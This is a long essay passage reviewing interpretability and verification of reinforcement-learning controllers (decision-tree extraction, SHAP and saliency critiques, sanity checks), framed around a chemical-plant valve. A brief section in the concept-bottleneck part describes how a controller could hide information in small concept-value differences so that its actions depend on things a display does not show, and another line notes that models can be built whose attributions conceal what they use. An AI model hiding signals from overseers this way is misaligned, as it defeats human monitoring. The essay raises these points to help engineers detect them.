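They had no equations of motion for Atari Pong itself, so they could only measure robustness, which is how far the inputs can shift before the action changes. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states with the 769-node tree. On a comparison network, the network verification tool Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Robustness is a weak property on its own, since a policy that keeps a valve shut regardless of its inputs is perfectly robust.

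The other test case was cart-pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. A decision tree with one test and two actions got a perfect score. The solver proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its balance point and settles there. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole from falling. They therefore replaced the network as teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a conventional controller computed from the system's equations, and extracted a tree with one test and a linear formula in each leaf. They proved this tree stable for every starting state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of balance by finding a Lyapunov function,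 a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is positive everywhere except at the balance point and always decreases. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the physics and does not apply to the learned network or the trees copied from it.

These methods take named quantities as inputs rather than camera pixels, which is a mild restriction in a chemical plant, where sensors already measure temperatures and pressures. They also need equations describing the system, which is a more serious restriction. A proof about an approximate model of a reactor covers the real reactor only as far as the approximation holds, and faults often make the approximation fail. Tree size is also a limit. The VIPER trees in these checks all had fewer than a thousand nodes. For the 7,967-node Pong tree trained without the weights, the robustness check alone took 36 to 40 seconds per state.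 For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes to earn 96% of the network's reward, and Bastani and colleagues report no verification of that tree.

### Deploying the tree or keeping the network

All of these proofs are about the tree, so they protect the plant only if the tree controls the valve. The network is then needed only during training, and how closely the tree matches it no longer matters. Engineers can judge the tree on its own performance and read it to see how the valve is controlled.

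If the network keeps control, perhaps because it performs better, the tree is only a surrogate. A reader of the toy Pong tree would then wrongly expect the network to miss the ball at the edge of the screen. The proof obtained after the repair would not apply to the network either. Rudin's objection that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere applies fully here, and the corridor example shows that the error can occur in the only state that matters.

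A developer can still use a surrogate to decide what to test on the network. An assessor who accepts the surrogate as a description of the network without such tests has approved a different controller from the one in operation.

### Optimal small trees

Copying a teacher policy has a further drawback when the tree must be small enough to read, because the copy can use some of its few leaves on situations it never reaches. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) illustrates this with a 12-by-12 grid of ice and holes in which the controller sometimes slips sideways. The best unrestricted policy often crosses the right side of the grid. A tree with eight leaves cannot reproduce that route and never reaches the right side, but VIPER still uses some of the leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. The remaining leaves are too few to avoid the holes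 on the left.

Vos and Verwer therefore drop the teacher and search for the best tree of a given size. They describe the whole problem to an optimisation solver. Some of its variables determine which input and threshold each branch tests, others determine the action in each leaf, and another set, $x_{s,a}$, records how often the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. The solver maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,R(s,a),$$

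where $R(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward. Constraints make the frequencies consistent with the way the system moves between states, and set $x_{s,a}$ to zero for every action that the tree does not choose. Given enough time, the solver proves that no better tree of that size exists.

The comparison with VIPER covered 13 small problems, using trees of at most seven tests and a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. On the 12-by-12 grid, the solver's tree scored 0.68 and VIPER's scored 0.19. On a traffic-light problem, the solver's tree scored 1.00 and VIPER's scored 0.98. VIPER clearly won on noughts and crosses, the largest problem, with 2,424 states, where the solver reached its two-hour limit.

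The method needs a list of every state and the probability of every transition, which nobody has for a refinery, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator. The more useful result for plant engineers may be that a good small tree may still exist even if a small tree trained to copy another controller performs badly.

### Programs and formulas

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues expressed policies in a small programming language made for the task. They trained a network and then searched for a program whose actions were close to the network's. In a car-racing simulator, the resulting programs drove more smoothly than networks and transferred more easily to settings absent from training.

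Kohler and colleagues (2024) convert trees into ordinary Python if-else statements. They also allow a test to compare two inputs, as in "ball position minus paddle position is below zero". A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase of many small steps. On the Atari games, such trees did not come close to the networks' performance.

The main practical gain is that an engineer can edit the code. According to the manual for Seaquest, a submarine game, players should rescue divers, but the score rewards shooting enemies, so the trained policies seldom brought divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up whenever it has collected a diver. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Nobody can make such a change to a network by editing its weights,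 but even with code, someone must first know that the behaviour is wrong.

Another of their programs shows that short code can be hard to understand. It reproduces every action in a human expert's fertiliser schedule for a simulated maize crop. The schedule applies fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing, but the program's tests subtract days since planting, grain weight or biomass from the amount of nitrogen. These differences mix units and mean nothing to a farmer, and the original schedule is much easier to read.

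A formula can be shorter still. Kohler and colleagues, in the 2025 study, print a complete controller for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With position $x$ and velocity $v$, it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left: }&\;0.969x-30.830v+0.575\\
\text{do nothing: }&-0.205x+22.592v-0.63\\
\text{push right: }&-0.763x+8.237v+0.054
\end{aligned}$$

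and takes the action with the highest value. Near the bottom of the valley, at $x=-0.5$, this means pushing left if the car is already rolling left faster than about 0.009, and otherwise pushing right until the car is close to top speed. A reader can work out from the formulas that the controller pushes the car the way it is already going. With 40 inputs and five actions there would be 205 coefficients, and no such reading would be possible.

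### Concept bottlenecks and the Pong shortcut

A concept bottleneck makes a controller base every decision on quantities that people have named. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built such controllers for nine Atari games. Software extracts the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Human-written functions then compute relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns to use these values to choose actions, and VIPER turns that network into a decision tree. With some guidance from the researchers on concepts and rewards, the controllers did at least about as well as networks that worked from pixels.

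In Pong, the controller had learned to track the opponent's paddle and made almost no use of the ball. The branch that led to one of the tree's actions tested the vertical distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues found that the opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle the steadier signal.

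They then hid the opponent while leaving it in play, and the controller fell to the level of random play. The pixel networks did too, although their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles and looked sensible. The maps correctly included the opponent but did not show how the networks used it. Hiding the opponent also gives the pixel networks an unfamiliar image, which could account for part of their drop. A gentler variant avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible and stopping it after it returns the ball, and many policies fail there too.

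To repair the controller, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of concepts and trained again. The new controller could play with the opponent visible or hidden. In their 2024 work on editable programs, Kohler and colleagues found that one of the six tests in their own Pong program used the opponent's position. They replaced it with the ball's position and did not need to retrain.

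The valve policy that used pressure alone, because temperature had always risen with it in the records, had learned the same kind of shortcut.

The Pong case also shows that an accurately named concept can carry information about something else, since the opponent's position stood in for the ball's. Some concept-based designs also send unnamed values directly to the part that chooses the action. Delfosse and colleagues leave out this side channel because it can carry hidden information. Even without one, a network that learns its concepts and actions together could use small differences in a concept's value as a code. If it output "pump healthy" as 0.93 by day and 0.91 by night, a later stage's actions could depend on the time of day while the display showed only a healthy pump. Fixed functions written by people, as in the Pong controller, give less opportunity for such encoding.

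People also have to choose the right concepts. A Seaquest controller that doesn't receive the oxygen level as an input cannot learn to surface for air, however readable its decision tree is.

### How much performance readability costs

The measured losses range from nothing to complete failure:

| Task | Readable controller | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | Tree, 769 nodes | Perfect score, same as the network | Bastani and colleagues |
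| 13 small problems | Trees with at most 7 tests | 0.92 or more in 8 problems, 0.43 to 0.70 in 5 (optimum = 1) | Vos and Verwer |
| 8 Atari games | Programs, 64 nodes | Equal to or better than the network in 6 | Kohler and colleagues, 2024 |
| Walker2d and Hopper (simulated robots) | Programs, 64 nodes | Fail to control the robot | Kohler and colleagues, 2024 |
| RoadRunner (Atari) | Trees | 99% and 103% of two networks' reward | Qian and colleagues |
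| Spacecraft landing | Trees | 46%, 55% and 82% of three networks' reward | Qian and colleagues |

The five weak results among the small problems all come from runs that reached the two-hour limit, so better small trees may exist for them. The spacecraft percentages depend on how well each original network performed. Rudin's claim that readable models often lose little performance holds for many of these tasks, but not for the walking robots.

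Kohler and colleagues (2025) found that the number of inputs best predicted how hard a task was for readable policies. Fairly readable policies solved Pong (20 inputs) and HalfCheetah (17), but none solved Seaquest (180). Delfosse and colleagues' concept-based controller slightly outscored their pixel network on Seaquest, though it had hand-written relations as inputs and was judged by a different standard. In Kohler's study, no type of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best compromise for Pong, and a small network did for the spacecraft.

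A plant with 40 sensors falls between these cases, and none of the tasks involves controlling a plant. Average reward is also a weak measure of safety, because a controller that earns 96% of the network's reward may be slightly slow in every run or may fail badly in one run out of 25.

### Where readability ends

Reading a policy can mean tracing one decision or understanding the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues estimate the effort of tracing a decision by the time a computer needs to run the policy as plain step-by-step code, and the effort of understanding the whole policy by the length of that code. Trees were easier to trace than networks by the first measure, but a network's code could be shorter than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters.

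The 769-node tree for Pong has 385 leaves. An engineer can follow one path through it in a few minutes, though some of the conditions on that path may be redundant. However, she cannot keep all 385 cases in mind and notice that one is missing. The HalfCheetah tree has almost 4,900 leaves. Vos and Verwer limit their trees to eight leaves and admit that the right limit is debatable. Experiments with people are needed to determine whether even a short model helps its readers notice errors.

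Software can verify trees that are much too large for a person to read. It checked the robustness of the Pong tree in seconds. It can also verify small networks, though Kohler and colleagues found that the time needed rises steeply with size. An assessor may therefore prefer a large tree with a proof to a small one without a proof, as long as the proof covers the property she cares about.

A tree's small size does not help a reader judge it if its inputs have no meaning. The Ms. Pac-Man trees of Qian and colleagues use 16 features that a network extracted from the screen. One path leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can follow these steps but cannot tell from them whether the action is sensible. The spacecraft surrogates are easier to judge because their inputs are speed, angle and whether the legs touch the ground.

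## What mathematics shows about attributions and decision trees

An engineer who sees an attribution score of zero for a pressure sensor will probably conclude that the controller would act the same at a slightly different pressure. This conclusion concerns only the model, so mathematicians can examine it by proof, without a plant or a simulator. For most neural networks, the conclusion is not safe to draw. Readers of decision trees can make a milder version of the same mistake.

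### A score of zero for a sensor that matters

Suppose a valve policy has one input, pressure, on a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (high). The command rises steadily from 0 to 1 (fully open) as pressure goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at pressure 1. A policy might learn this if the highest readings in training mostly came from faulty sensors.

At pressure 1 with baseline 0, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give pressure a score of 0. They have no choice, because both methods are *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output:

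$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline, which can be one state or a set of states. The command is 0 at both ends, so there is no difference to attribute. Yet lowering the pressure to 0.9 raises the command to 0.2.

Two other policies make the problem clearer:

| Policy | Command at 0 | Command at 0.9 | Command at 1 | Score at pressure 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
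| Rises to 1 at pressure 0.5, then falls to 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully open up to pressure 0.5, then falls to 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |

The policy that rises and falls has the same score as the one that is always shut, although only the first responds to a small drop in pressure. At every pressure above 0.5, it also behaves exactly like the policy that starts fully open, but their scores differ. Running the policy once at 0.9 shows whether it responds, which cannot be determined from the score.

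### Sensitivity, specificity and guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the same thing can happen with almost any neural network. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. She sees the scores $\phi$ for one state and has to decide whether the output responds when input $j$ moves by up to $\delta$. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that she answers "it responds", $\mathcal F_0$ the set of models that don't respond, and $\mathcal F_1$ a set of models that do. Her answers are then as good as their worst case:

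$$\text{Specificity}=\min_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(\phi(f))\big],\qquad \text{Sensitivity}=\min_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\phi(f)).$$

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "it responds" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For any such guesser the two add up to 1. The theorem is that no way of reading the scores does better:

$$\text{Specificity}\le 1-\text{Sensitivity}.$$

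It applies to every attribution method that is complete and *linear*. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score its own function would give it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The two valve policies are enough for the proof. The user sees a score of 0 for both the policy that rises and falls and the one that is always shut, so she answers "it responds" with the same probability $h(0)$ in both cases. Her sensitivity is therefore at most $h(0)$ and her specificity at most $1-h(0)$.

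Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such a pair for any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, such as rising and falling:

1. Choose how the output should behave within $\delta$ of the current reading.
2. Build a model that depends on this input alone, behaves as chosen in that neighbourhood, and continues as a straight line outside it.
3. By completeness, the score is the current output minus the average output over the baseline. Tilting the line outside the neighbourhood changes that average, so the score can take any value while the local behaviour stays the same.
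4. Repeat with the other behaviour and aim for the same score.

The construction needs two assumptions. At least part of the baseline, even a single training example, must lie outside the neighbourhood. The class of models must also be rich enough to contain these pieced-together functions. Networks of ordinary size with ReLU units, a common building block, meet this condition because they compute functions made of straight pieces. Limiting how steeply the output can change does not make the scores reliable. The proof covers the marginal version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to later work.

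The scores remain unreliable even for very small changes, because they still depend on what the model does at a distant baseline. The plain gradient, which uses no baseline, becomes reliable if the change is small enough. For the policy that rises and falls, the slope just below pressure 1 is −2, which correctly indicates that the valve opens as pressure drops.

### Do ordinary models behave this badly?

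A defender of SHAP can fairly object that all this concerns the worst case. A method would fail the test above even if it misled users about only one network in a million, and nobody builds controllers to fool an attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection with a mathematical argument and experimental evidence.

A feature's attribution score can have the opposite sign to the model's slope even in very simple models, such as $f(x)=ax^2-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x=1$, with a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is between 0.5 and 1, this happens for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, when $a=1$ and the mean square is 0.75, raising $x$ raises the output, but the score is −0.75.

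The experiments used ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations and the ages of abalone) and three were collections of small images. For 20 test examples, inputs were moved one at a time by up to 10% of their range in each direction, and the network's output was recorded. The test was whether the attribution scores could be used to tell if raising an input gives a higher output than lowering it, and if the output is unusually sensitive to that input.

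SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always performed close to random guessing. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, every method performed about as well as random guessing.

I would not take the results for direction quite at face value.

The test counted a high score as a sign that raising the input raises the output. For a linear model with weight $w$, the score is $w$ times the input minus the baseline, so a reading below the baseline gets a negative score even if raising it would raise the output. This may be part of the reason Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average input as baseline than with the lowest values, which no reading can fall below. An engineer who corrected for the sign would probably do better on nearly linear networks. The theorem already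 allows for any such correction. The experiments, which included no controllers, interpreted scores without one, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published examples of practitioners doing the same.

### When the scores can be trusted

Simple models escape the theorem. If the model is linear, dividing a score by the input's distance from the baseline gives the exact weight.

A zero Shapley score is also more informative when the controller is known to be monotonic. Suppose the command never falls when pressure rises, whatever the other readings are. The changes that the Shapley rule averages for pressure then all have the same sign, so they average to zero only if each is zero. With a single baseline state whose pressure is above or below the current pressure, a zero score means that moving the pressure anywhere between the two leaves the command unchanged. It gives no information about pressures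 outside that range. The zero for the policy that rises and falls was misleading because that policy is not monotonic.

A zero can also be the right answer to a different question. When the baseline was the morning's high pressure, for example, the score measured only what had changed since then. The same number can mislead when someone uses it to predict a response. Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example from *Nature*, in which Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the trial's measured outcome.

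Correlated sensors cause a separate problem, even when the goal is only to rank them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint whose proof has been verified with the Lean proof checker, shows that when inputs are strongly correlated (collinear), no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. For example, retraining could produce either of the two valve policies that behaved identically on past records, one using only pressure and the other only temperature. A faithful ranking would swap the sensors when the policy changed, a stable one would be wrong about one of the policies, and one that tied them would be incomplete. For a plant, a tie is the safest of these, as long as the display makes clear that the records cannot separate the two sensors.

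### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs until it is answered. To find out whether moving an input by up to $\delta$ can raise the output by at least $\varepsilon$, an engineer tries $n$ random values in that range and answers yes if any of them raises it. This never produces a false alarm. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, their formula for the sensitivity is

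$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. When ten inputs can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. Their SHAP calculations for the tables used more, about 50,000 runs per example, because they combined 100 background samples with 500 subsets of inputs.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For 40 sensors, the same formula gives about $2\times10^{16}$ runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that only queries the model can use far fewer.

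Engineers rarely need to search all those combinations, because they know how sensors fail. If each of 40 sensors can stick at its lowest, highest or last normal value, 120 runs cover every failure of one sensor in a given state, and another 7,020 cover every failure of two. Like the scores, these runs show how the policy responds, not how the vessel behaves.

### Irrelevant inputs that outrank relevant ones

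Another criticism comes from logic. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva consider sets of inputs whose current values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other inputs take. Such a set is an *abductive explanation* if removing any one of its inputs would break the guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. They ask whether an irrelevant input can get a higher Shapley score than a relevant one, and whether a relevant input can score zero.

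*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) points out that this fault lies in the exact values, whereas earlier critics had mostly blamed tools that approximate them.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their inputs have no names, but we can read the output as a change in valve opening:

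| Change in opening | Temperature normal | Temperature high |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure normal | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Pressure high | 1 | 1 |

In the state where both readings are high, the output is 1. High pressure guarantees this by itself, so pressure is relevant and temperature is not. If all four states are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither reading is known, 1 when only pressure is known, and 1.25 when only temperature is known. Pressure therefore adds 0.25 if it is known first and subtracts 0.25 if it is known second, which averages to a SHAP score of 0. Temperature adds 0.5 if it is known first and nothing if it is known second, so its score is 0.25.

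These scores would mislead an engineer about which sensor failure matters more. If the pressure sensor sticks at normal, the output jumps to 1.5, while a stuck temperature sensor changes nothing. The ranking is still wrong with the single baseline in which both readings are normal, since pressure then scores 0.5 and temperature 1. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models whose scores mislead in the same way, so the problem can affect smooth controllers too.

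These examples prove that the fault exists but don't show how common it is, a question that *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves to future research. Relevance is also a crude measure. An input counts as relevant even if it matters only in a combination of readings that could never occur, and if the command is continuous, someone has to decide how large a change in the command counts.

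The proposed correction keeps Shapley's rule. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the fault lies entirely in the value function, the average output when only some inputs are known. Létoffé and colleagues replace it with

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if fixing the inputs in }S\text{ guarantees the output}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the valve example, pressure now scores 1 and temperature 0. In general, an input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

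*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduces nuSHAP, a tool that estimates these scores. For decision trees and some other models, software can check the guarantee efficiently. For complex models, nuSHAP checks only a sample of states, so a "guarantee" means only that the sample contained no counterexample. This gives little assurance to an assessor worried about states missing from the data.

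Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs in the nuSHAP and SHAP rankings on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation", but their averages are more mixed: 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, about 0.7 and 0.5 on two others, and less than 0.45 on the remaining eight. Disagreement with nuSHAP also can't show that SHAP is wrong, because the two tools measure different things. The hand-worked examples are better evidence. Létoffé and colleagues nevertheless want researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions that rest on SHAP.

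### Tree conditions that play no part

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) applies the same logic to decision trees. It begins with a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read a message. If the message is long, the tree predicts "skips". If it is short and starts a new thread, the tree predicts "reads". If it is short and continues an old thread, the tree predicts "reads" for a known author and "skips" for an unknown one.

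The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three conditions. The tree also predicts "reads" for a short message by a known author in a new thread, so the condition about the thread doesn't affect this prediction. Someone who took the path as the explanation would wrongly expect a new thread to change the prediction.

Redundancy of this kind is common. Izza and colleagues used a commercial tool to train trees at most six levels deep. On a dataset about cars, 86% of the paths contained at least one unnecessary condition, and on census data 33% did, though a few trees had none. Trees proved optimal by an algorithm can also contain redundancy. In one such tree for noughts and crosses, a path tests the centre and two corners, but the corners alone determine the outcome. Izza and colleagues also prove that even the smallest possible tree for a function can have paths that are arbitrarily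 longer than necessary. An earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), found redundancy in a textbook tree with only three paths.

Software can remove the unnecessary conditions with an exact method. It compares the path with every path that leads to a different outcome and notes which conditions conflict. The shortened explanation has to keep at least one conflicting condition for each of those paths. In the message tree, the path for long messages conflicts only on length, and the path for short follow-ups by unknown authors conflicts only on the author. The explanation therefore keeps the conditions on length and author and drops the one on the thread. Izza and colleagues report that the computing time is negligible.

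They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means having short explanations. This seems too harsh for a controller. A path may include redundant conditions, but as long as all its conditions hold, no other sensor can change the action. A redundant condition might make an engineer check a sensor that doesn't matter in that state, whereas a zero attribution might lead her to ignore one that does. The small valve tree with four different openings has no redundant conditions, because each leaf has its own action. In the 385-leaf Pong tree, where many leaves must share an action, it would make sense to run the software before anyone reads a path.

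## Tests of whether explanations are true of trained models

Researchers who train an agent to play a video game often present a saliency map, a heat map of the screen, alongside a claim about what the agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined the evidence for such claims. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps this way, making 46 claims in total. All 46 took a bright region to be something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only 3 had any further experimental support, and for one of those the support was just more saliency maps from other runs.

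Some of the claims are hard to disprove. For example, it is difficult to think of an observation that would refute the claim that an agent noticed a diver on the screen but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues proposed a fixed form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a certain situation, and it therefore behaves in a certain way. They tested three claims of this form by changing the game and watching the saliency map.

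### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular explanation of how trained agents play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The explanation is that agents dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. Saliency maps appear to support this because the gap in the bricks is bright. If an agent aims at tunnels, the bright patch should look the same wherever the tunnel is. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, gap included, the patch faded as the gap moved left and grew stronger as it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. They report this result as plots, without a correlation coefficient.

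The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The score was often as bright as the player's figure in the saliency map, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random values, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its usual course. The correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency were only 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The map correctly showed that the score matters to this agent, but not which changes to the score would do the most damage.

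The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues reported no correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. In their table, however, one of the five enemies was somewhat more salient when it was closer (a correlation of −0.275, too strong for chance in that many frames), and another was slightly less salient. When the researchers moved the enemies experimentally, the correlations shrank to between −0.063 and 0.039, so the one pattern that supported the claim disappeared.

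Altering the game in this way is a stronger test than the blurring used to produce many saliency maps. Blurring the patch of screen around an enemy leaves the enemy where it was and produces a picture that the game would never draw, so the network's response may mean nothing. If an experimenter instead moves the enemy in the game's internal state, the game draws a normal picture with the enemy in a new position. A claim that the network avoids nearby enemies is about how it responds to changes like this, so blurring the screen cannot refute it. The equivalent test for the cooling valve is to heat the simulated vessel and let the pressure rise, instead of overwriting the temperature reading.

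The Breakout map may have correctly shown what the network used, and people may have generalised too far from it, if the agent had learned to respond to a gap only on the right-hand side. A reader cannot tell this from the map without moving the bricks. Similarly, nobody could see from the sensible-looking Pong maps that the networks depended on the opponent's paddle. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

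### Randomized networks

An earlier, cruder test checked whether an explanation changes when the model is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. Saliency maps made from plain gradients changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same picture throughout, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation's maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

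In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks could not have learned what a zero looks like, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten zero.

Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Once the top layers were randomized, the signs of its scores bore no relation to the original signs, but people could still make out the bird in the picture after several more layers had been randomized. Each score is multiplied by the input's distance from its baseline, so the input's shape remains visible whatever the gradients are. Similarly, a plant sensor reading far from normal will tend to get a large score even from a network that has learned nothing.

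*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether Guided Backpropagation passes the test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. A likely reason for its earlier failure is that a map of an image with one central object can show little more than that object's outline.

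The test is still worth running on a controller, because it takes little time and a method that fails it on the plant's own data cannot help anyone debug the model. Other metrics do not replace it. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the methods that failed had performed very well on other metrics. Passing shows only that the attribution scores depend in some way on the model's weights, which can also be true of a badly wrong explanation.

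### Planted shortcuts

A harder test is to give the model a fault and see whether the explanation exposes it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of the youngest patients, so that a network could estimate bone age from the tag. In other training sets, the signal was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as having learned the shortcut only if adding the signal to an unrelated image switched the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time. For the clean comparison networks, that figure had to be below 10%.

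Attributions revealed the tag and the stripes to someone who knew about them and looked at images that contained them, but were less effective for the blur. An engineer who does not suspect a signal may only have images without it, and on those images, attributions from faulty and clean networks were too similar to warn of the fault reliably. Attributions also sometimes highlighted the signal when the network did not rely on it.

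Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions. The rest also saw either attributions, the most influential training images, or the model's dependence on named concepts. None of these explanations helped people who had not been told what to look for. Among those who had been told, the study found evidence of a benefit only from the concept-based method, and only for visible signals.

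This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use attributions to find unsuspected faults. An engineer who already suspects the tag does not need a heat map, because she can paste the tag onto an X-ray and see whether the prediction changes.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, and first criticized the measurements. Adebayo and colleagues had compared heat maps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical. Cardozo and colleagues made up two explainers, an ideal one that always reveals the shortcut and one that outputs pure noise. On the measure meant for unknown shortcuts, the ideal explainer scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure barely distinguishes a perfect method from a useless one. The experiment with 200 people does not depend on this measure.

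They then replaced the human judge with software. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a single heat map which kind of network had produced it. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for networks it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. The heat maps evidently contain information about the shortcut that people often cannot see. However, the classifier was trained on networks with that same shortcut, so someone had to think of the shortcut first. An engineer could use this approach to screen for known sensor shortcuts, but it has not been shown to find unknown ones.

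### Methods that disagree about one model

Different attribution methods often give different answers about the same network. The 2018 maps of one bird ranged from edge drawings to coarse patches, and the two versions of SHAP in the lever-pushing robot gave more weight to different sensors for a single movement. Once an engineer has ruled out different baselines or outputs as the cause, she needs evidence from outside the explanations to settle the disagreement, because the better-looking picture may not be the more accurate one.

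Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that their explanations are true of the model. In some of the randomization experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input gave matching results. Both methods multiply gradients by inputs, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from either one alone. Someone can also deliberately build a model whose attributions conceal what it uses.

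### Scoring faithfulness by removing inputs

The usual outside evidence comes from removing inputs one at a time, as occlusion does, and recording how much the output changes. A common faithfulness score is the correlation between these changes and the attribution:

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\rho(\gamma,\alpha),$$

where $\gamma$ lists the effect of removing each input and $\alpha$ lists the attribution scores.

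Suppose that removing pressure lowers a valve opening by 30 percentage points, removing temperature lowers it by 20, and removing coolant flow changes nothing. Attribution scores of 25, 20 and 5 for these inputs, in that order, have a faithfulness of almost exactly 1, while scores of 5, 20 and 25 have a faithfulness of −0.89. Doubling every score would leave both results unchanged, so the measure reflects the scores' proportions but not their absolute size.

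A related measure, monotonicity, counts how often an input contributes more than the next input in the ranking.

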